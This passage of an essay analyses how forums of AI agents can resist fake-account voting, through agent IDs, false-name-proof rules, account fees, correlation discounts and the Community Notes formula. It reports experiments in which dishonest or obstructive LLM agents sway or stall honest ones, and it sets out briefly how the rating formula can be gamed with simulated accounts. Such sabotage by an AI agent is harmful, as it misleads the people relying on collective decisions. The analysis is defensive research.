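The objection is weaker when a forum requires verification for voting than when it requires it for reading. A forum can let anyone's program read every page, accept posts from unlisted agents, and ask for a verified operator only when it counts opinions. Chan and colleagues also want services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on how fast those agents can act.

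Some agents will stay unlisted whatever the rules are. The operators of several 2026 campaigns ran open-weight models themselves, so no deployer could issue them an ID, and many honest people also run their own models. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic ID service for such people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. The service would keep hobbyists from being locked out, but it would also let an attacker collect a thousand IDs unless it checked applicants first, which would make it another gatekeeper.

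## Can votes be counted so that extra accounts gain nothing?

Personhood checks, trust links and agent IDs all let some extra accounts through, so a forum might look for a voting rule that makes those accounts worthless. Majority voting doesn't do this. If 60 members vote yes and 40 vote no, an operator on the losing side can tie the vote with 20 fake accounts and win it with 21, which is only 17% of the 121 votes cast. The operator needs just one more fake than the size of the lead, so three are enough to reverse a vote of 51 to 49.

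### Rules that ignore extra accounts

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting more votes through extra accounts. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out what form such a rule must take if it also treats all options alike and never makes anyone worse off for having voted. With two options, the best such rule picks an option if every vote supports it and otherwise tosses a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1 (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008, *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*).

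When yes and no have one vote each, a rule that treats the options alike must give each a 50% chance of winning. Suppose a second yes vote arrives. It may come from the first yes voter's extra account, so it must not raise the chance of yes above 50%. It may also come from a new honest voter, whose vote must not hurt their own side, so it must not lower the chance either. The chance therefore stays at 50%, and the same argument applies to every further yes vote.

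With more than two options, the best such rule picks two at random and applies the same test to that pair. A rule without randomness can't meet all three conditions if voters may rank the options in any order, according to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025).

A forum can avoid the coin toss by favouring one option. For example, it could keep a post up unless every voter wants it removed. Fifty accounts then have no more power than one, either to remove the post or to keep it. But an operator who wants to protect a post needs only one account to block a removal that everyone else supports.

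### When extra votes cost something

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer asked what changes if the first vote is free and each further vote costs something. Let c be that cost as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote, their rule gives the leading option a winning chance of

1/2 + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

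With c at 0.01, a vote of 60 to 40 gives yes a 70% chance. One more vote would raise that by one percentage point, which is worth exactly what the vote costs, so nobody gains by buying it. A lead of 1/(2c) votes, or 50 here, makes the result certain. In a large electorate, smaller leads become rare, so the rule nearly always picks the option an honest majority vote would pick.

But c can be very small. Suppose that winning is worth $10,000 to operator A, the seller of the backup program. If an account requires only a ten-cent phone check, c is 0.00001 and the result isn't certain until one side leads by 50,000 votes. If an account requires a $30 personhood credential, a lead of 167 votes is enough. The forum also has to guess the largest amount that anyone could gain from the vote.

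The rule also fails when voters on the same side share the cost of extra votes. With c at 0.15 and two votes on each side, the two yes voters can agree to cast one extra vote each. This raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such deals, but votes have little effect on its result. At 60 to 40 with c at 0.01, it gives yes a 50.4% chance, compared with 70% under the first rule.

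Bulk discounts on accounts also weaken the protection. In *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014), the lead counts for less if each extra account is cheaper than the one before. If yes leads 60 to 40, its chance of winning then exceeds 50% only by the difference in cost between 60 accounts and 40, measured as a share of the prize. If 40 accounts cost 20% of the prize and 60 cost 23%, yes has a 53% chance.

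### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

Most forums would rather keep majority voting and charge for accounts. An attack then pays if the prize is larger than the number of accounts needed times the expected cost of each. (If success is uncertain, the prize has to be multiplied by the chance of success.)

Suppose 1,000 honest members vote 600 to 400, so an attacker needs 201 fake votes to reverse the result. For each new account, the forum charges a $5 fee, takes a $50 deposit and requires a three-month wait before voting. Just before the vote, it catches 10% of the fake accounts and keeps their deposits, so the attacker has to open about 224. The table is based on a cost of $3 a month to keep each account active and an interest rate of 5% a year on borrowed money.

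| Charge | Cost of 224 accounts |
|---|---|
| Fee | $1,120 |
| Lost deposits | $1,120 |
| Interest on all deposits | $140 |
| Upkeep during the wait | $2,016 |
| Total | $4,396 |

Operator A would still make a profit on a $10,000 prize. The deposits tie up $11,200, but A gets most of it back. They would deter A much more if the forum caught half of the accounts. A can also reuse the accounts that aren't caught, which spreads the cost over later votes.

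Honest members pay the same charges, though they usually have far less at stake than an attacker. Someone who only wants to report that an archive opened correctly may not pay $5 to do so. If the charges drive away seven in ten honest voters from both sides, the vote becomes 180 to 120. The attacker then needs 61 votes instead of 201, and the attack costs about $1,330. That is still far more than it would cost with free accounts, but the forum loses most of its members' opinions and more than two-thirds of the protection the charges were meant to provide. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) observe in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that organisations wanting many participants are reluctant to adopt measures that discourage participation.

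Wagman and Conitzer suggest repaying honest voters with something useless in duplicate, such as a coupon that each person can use only once. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only some of the voters. The organiser looks at how people voted, chooses certain groups of votes, and checks whether the votes in each group came from different people. If they didn't, the organiser discards some of them. A forum could then leave most members unchecked, though it would still need a reliable way to check the rest.

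Charging more for each additional account would spare people who have only one, but the forum would have to know which accounts belong to the same person, and attackers hide this. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens held in online wallets. Some people want DAOs to limit the power of the rich by adopting quadratic voting, in which a wallet's votes are the square root of its tokens. A wallet with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes. But if opening and using a wallet costs one token, its owner can split the tokens among 5,000 wallets, leaving one in each, and have 5,000 votes. Doubling the cost per wallet would reduce this only to about 3,536.

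Bennett and colleagues proved that no fixed charge per wallet solves the problem, because an attacker's votes still grow in proportion to the money spent. They also recalculated 50 real votes under different rules. At Uniswap, a DAO, matching all the votes cast would take tokens worth about $300 million under the usual rule of one vote per token, but only about $75,000 under quadratic voting. Refundable deposits only tie up an attacker's money, and waiting periods don't stop someone who prepares the wallets months ahead.

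### Discounting voices that err together

Instead of charging for accounts, a forum can give less weight to accounts that tend to make the same mistakes. The usual formula treats n voices as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. It comes from survey statistics. If n estimates each have variance v, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be just as precise. Bara shows that the discount is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. For yes-or-no votes it is a rule of thumb.

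| Voices | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

If votes are discounted for correlation, a group of accounts can never count for more than 1/r independent votes, where r is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10, and an attacker who adds 900 accounts to an existing 100 gains less than one extra vote.

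A forum could estimate r from old questions whose answers are now known. Suppose two accounts were each wrong on 20% of these questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If both were wrong on 12%, the correlation would be (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

An attacker can easily manipulate this estimate. Operator A's accounts can disagree on most questions, which don't matter to A, and agree only when the answer affects A's sales. If fifty such accounts lower their measured correlation to 0.02, they count as 25 voices. Ninety honest agents that share a base model don't try to look different. If their errors correlate at 0.7, close to what Bara measured for one small model's reading errors, all ninety count as 1.4 voices.

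Comparing what the accounts write doesn't stop extra accounts from gaining influence. Bara tested a program that grouped four reports at a time by the similarity of their explanations. Rewording the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Changing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance.

A forum could assume a minimum correlation, such as 0.05, between any two accounts whose operators it hasn't verified. No crowd of unverified accounts could count for more than 20 voices. But 10,000 honest members would also count as about 20 voices, while 100 opponents would count as about 17. Like Conitzer's coin toss, this rule removes nearly all the advantage of a large honest majority along with the gain from extra accounts.

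The discount suits questions of fact. It is harder to defend when members vote on their preferences, such as which rules the forum should have, because it would give ninety separate operators a combined 1.4 votes.

### Agreement between usual opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, counts support for a note only if it comes from people who usually disagree. Users write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system models the rating that user u gives to note n as

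μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the average rating and i(u) is how generously the user rates. f(u) is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, based on their past ratings, and f(n) is the note's position on the same scale. The remaining term, i(n), is the support that shared viewpoints don't explain, and it has to reach 0.40 before X shows the note.

This amounts to drawing a line through a graph of users' positions and their ratings, and reading off its height in the middle. Suppose 90 users at −0.5 rate a note helpful and 10 users at +0.5 rate it unhelpful. The line falls from 1 to 0, so its height in the middle is 0.5, even though 90% of users liked the note. A second note that 80% of users on each side find helpful gets a flat line at 0.8. Another 900 supporters at −0.5 wouldn't move the first note's line at all. (The example leaves out μ, the users' generosity and a correction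 for small numbers of ratings.)

The correction for small numbers makes a quick attack harder. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the correction has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note whose ratings average 0.6 after the other adjustments therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The correction also holds back good notes. X publishes only about 9% of the notes users write, and these appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people have already seen it.

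An operator can get around the rule by making its own accounts look like opponents. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past data from X. It gave 100 simulated accounts 100 ratings each, chosen to place them at different points on the scale, and they ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4. These accounts can then all rate the same note as helpful, and the formula treats their agreement as support from both sides.

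Fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that range could push 7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach the ends of the scale. Ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans. So few ratings could not push over any of the notes that users clearly considered unhelpful.

These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and a note that an attacker gets published attracts new ratings, which may get it hidden again. Because of the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings from users the system asked to rate it. If that score differs too much from the original, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose which users the system asks, so if it asked 1% of them, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many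 accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per note. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system in detail but also have an interest in its reputation.

Selvam and colleagues found that the formula sometimes raises a note's score after a "not helpful" rating. If all the raters so far are on the left and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from the far left tilts the line and raises its middle. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of several notes that X has already published. Under this rule, a supportive rating never counts against a note, and one extra hostile rating can't undo the evidence for publishing it. But the rule also removes the nine imaginary zeros, which are part of the defence against coordinated support.

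Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters weren't coordinating. The algorithm normally ignores raters who often disagree with the final result, but by then the bad raters were determining the result. The simulation left out some of X's safeguards, and the algorithm missed more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

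On X, AI systems may write notes, but people rate them. On a forum of agents, the raters would be agents too, and they might divide mainly by base model instead of by political camp. Agreement across models would then carry extra weight, which could reduce the influence of errors shared by copies of one model. An attacker would respond by running accounts on several models.

### How large a share of fakes can a forum survive?

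Some voting rules are designed to protect the honest members' decision even when a certain share of the voters are fake. In their work on Sybil-resilient social choice, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon use the status quo as the default. They want a rule to be safe, meaning fakes can't force a change that honest members oppose, and live, meaning honest members can still make changes that the fakes oppose.

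If at most a share s of the votes are fake, a forum can ensure that every change has the support of most honest voters by requiring more than (1 + s)/2 of all votes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 votes are fake, so s is 10% and a change needs 551 votes. The fakes supply at most 100, so at least 451 of the 900 honest voters must agree. If the fakes oppose the change, it needs 551 honest votes, or 61% of the honest voters. With 300 fakes opposed, it needs 651 of the 700 honest votes, or 93%. Once a third of the votes are fake, the fakes can block any change, even if all the honest voters support it.

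Low turnout among honest members makes this worse, because an operator can make every fake account vote. If only 300 of the 900 honest members vote, the same 100 fake accounts cast a quarter of the votes, and a threshold designed to tolerate 10% fake votes is no longer safe.

The limit of one third also appears in a classical result about computers that must agree on a decision when some are faulty or hostile and messages may be delayed. Suppose three of ten participants are faulty. Nobody can wait for more than seven replies, because the faulty three may never answer. Any two groups of seven have at least four members in common, so at least one honest participant belongs to both and gives both the same answer. This prevents the groups from confirming conflicting decisions. With three faulty participants out of nine, two groups of six may share only the faulty three, who can tell each group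 something different.

Such protocols ensure that honest participants reach the same decision, though it may be wrong. They also assume that honest participants follow fixed rules whatever the others tell them, which language models don't do when they reach agreement by discussion. In the chatroom experiments described earlier, dishonest agents made up a tenth of the group and persuaded almost half of the honest ones.

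In Sun, Liu and colleagues' *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), three honest agents running on GPT-4o tried to gather at the same point on a line within ten rounds. They succeeded 95% of the time when the fourth agent was also honest, 86% when it was an attacker, and 83% when it was an attacker trained for the task. A suitable protocol could tolerate one attacker among four, which is within the classical limit, but these agents only exchanged messages.

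A single uncooperative agent did more damage when Chugh and colleagues had agents schedule a meeting between a professor and five teaching assistants in a group chat. When all the agents were honest, they succeeded in 60% or 80% of runs, depending on the models. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, the others booked a meeting in only 10% or 50% of runs. Nobody had told the agents how many people had to attend for the meeting to go ahead, so one refusal could hold up everyone. A fixed quorum would have prevented this, but the experiment did not test one.

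The table compares the shares of fake or hostile participants that these methods tolerate.

| Method | What it protects | Tolerated share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, honest members split 60 to 40 | The honest majority's choice | Under 17% |
| Status quo with a raised threshold | Safety, and changes that all honest voters want | Under 33% |
| Classical agreement protocol with delayed messages | One shared decision among honest participants | Under 33% |
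| Community Notes formula, simulated | Publication of helpful notes | Under about 12% |

These limits are all shares of accounts, and none of the methods stops an operator from opening more accounts. A forum of 1,000 honest agents reaches the one-third limit when an operator adds 500 fake accounts. At ten cents per phone check, those accounts would cost $50.
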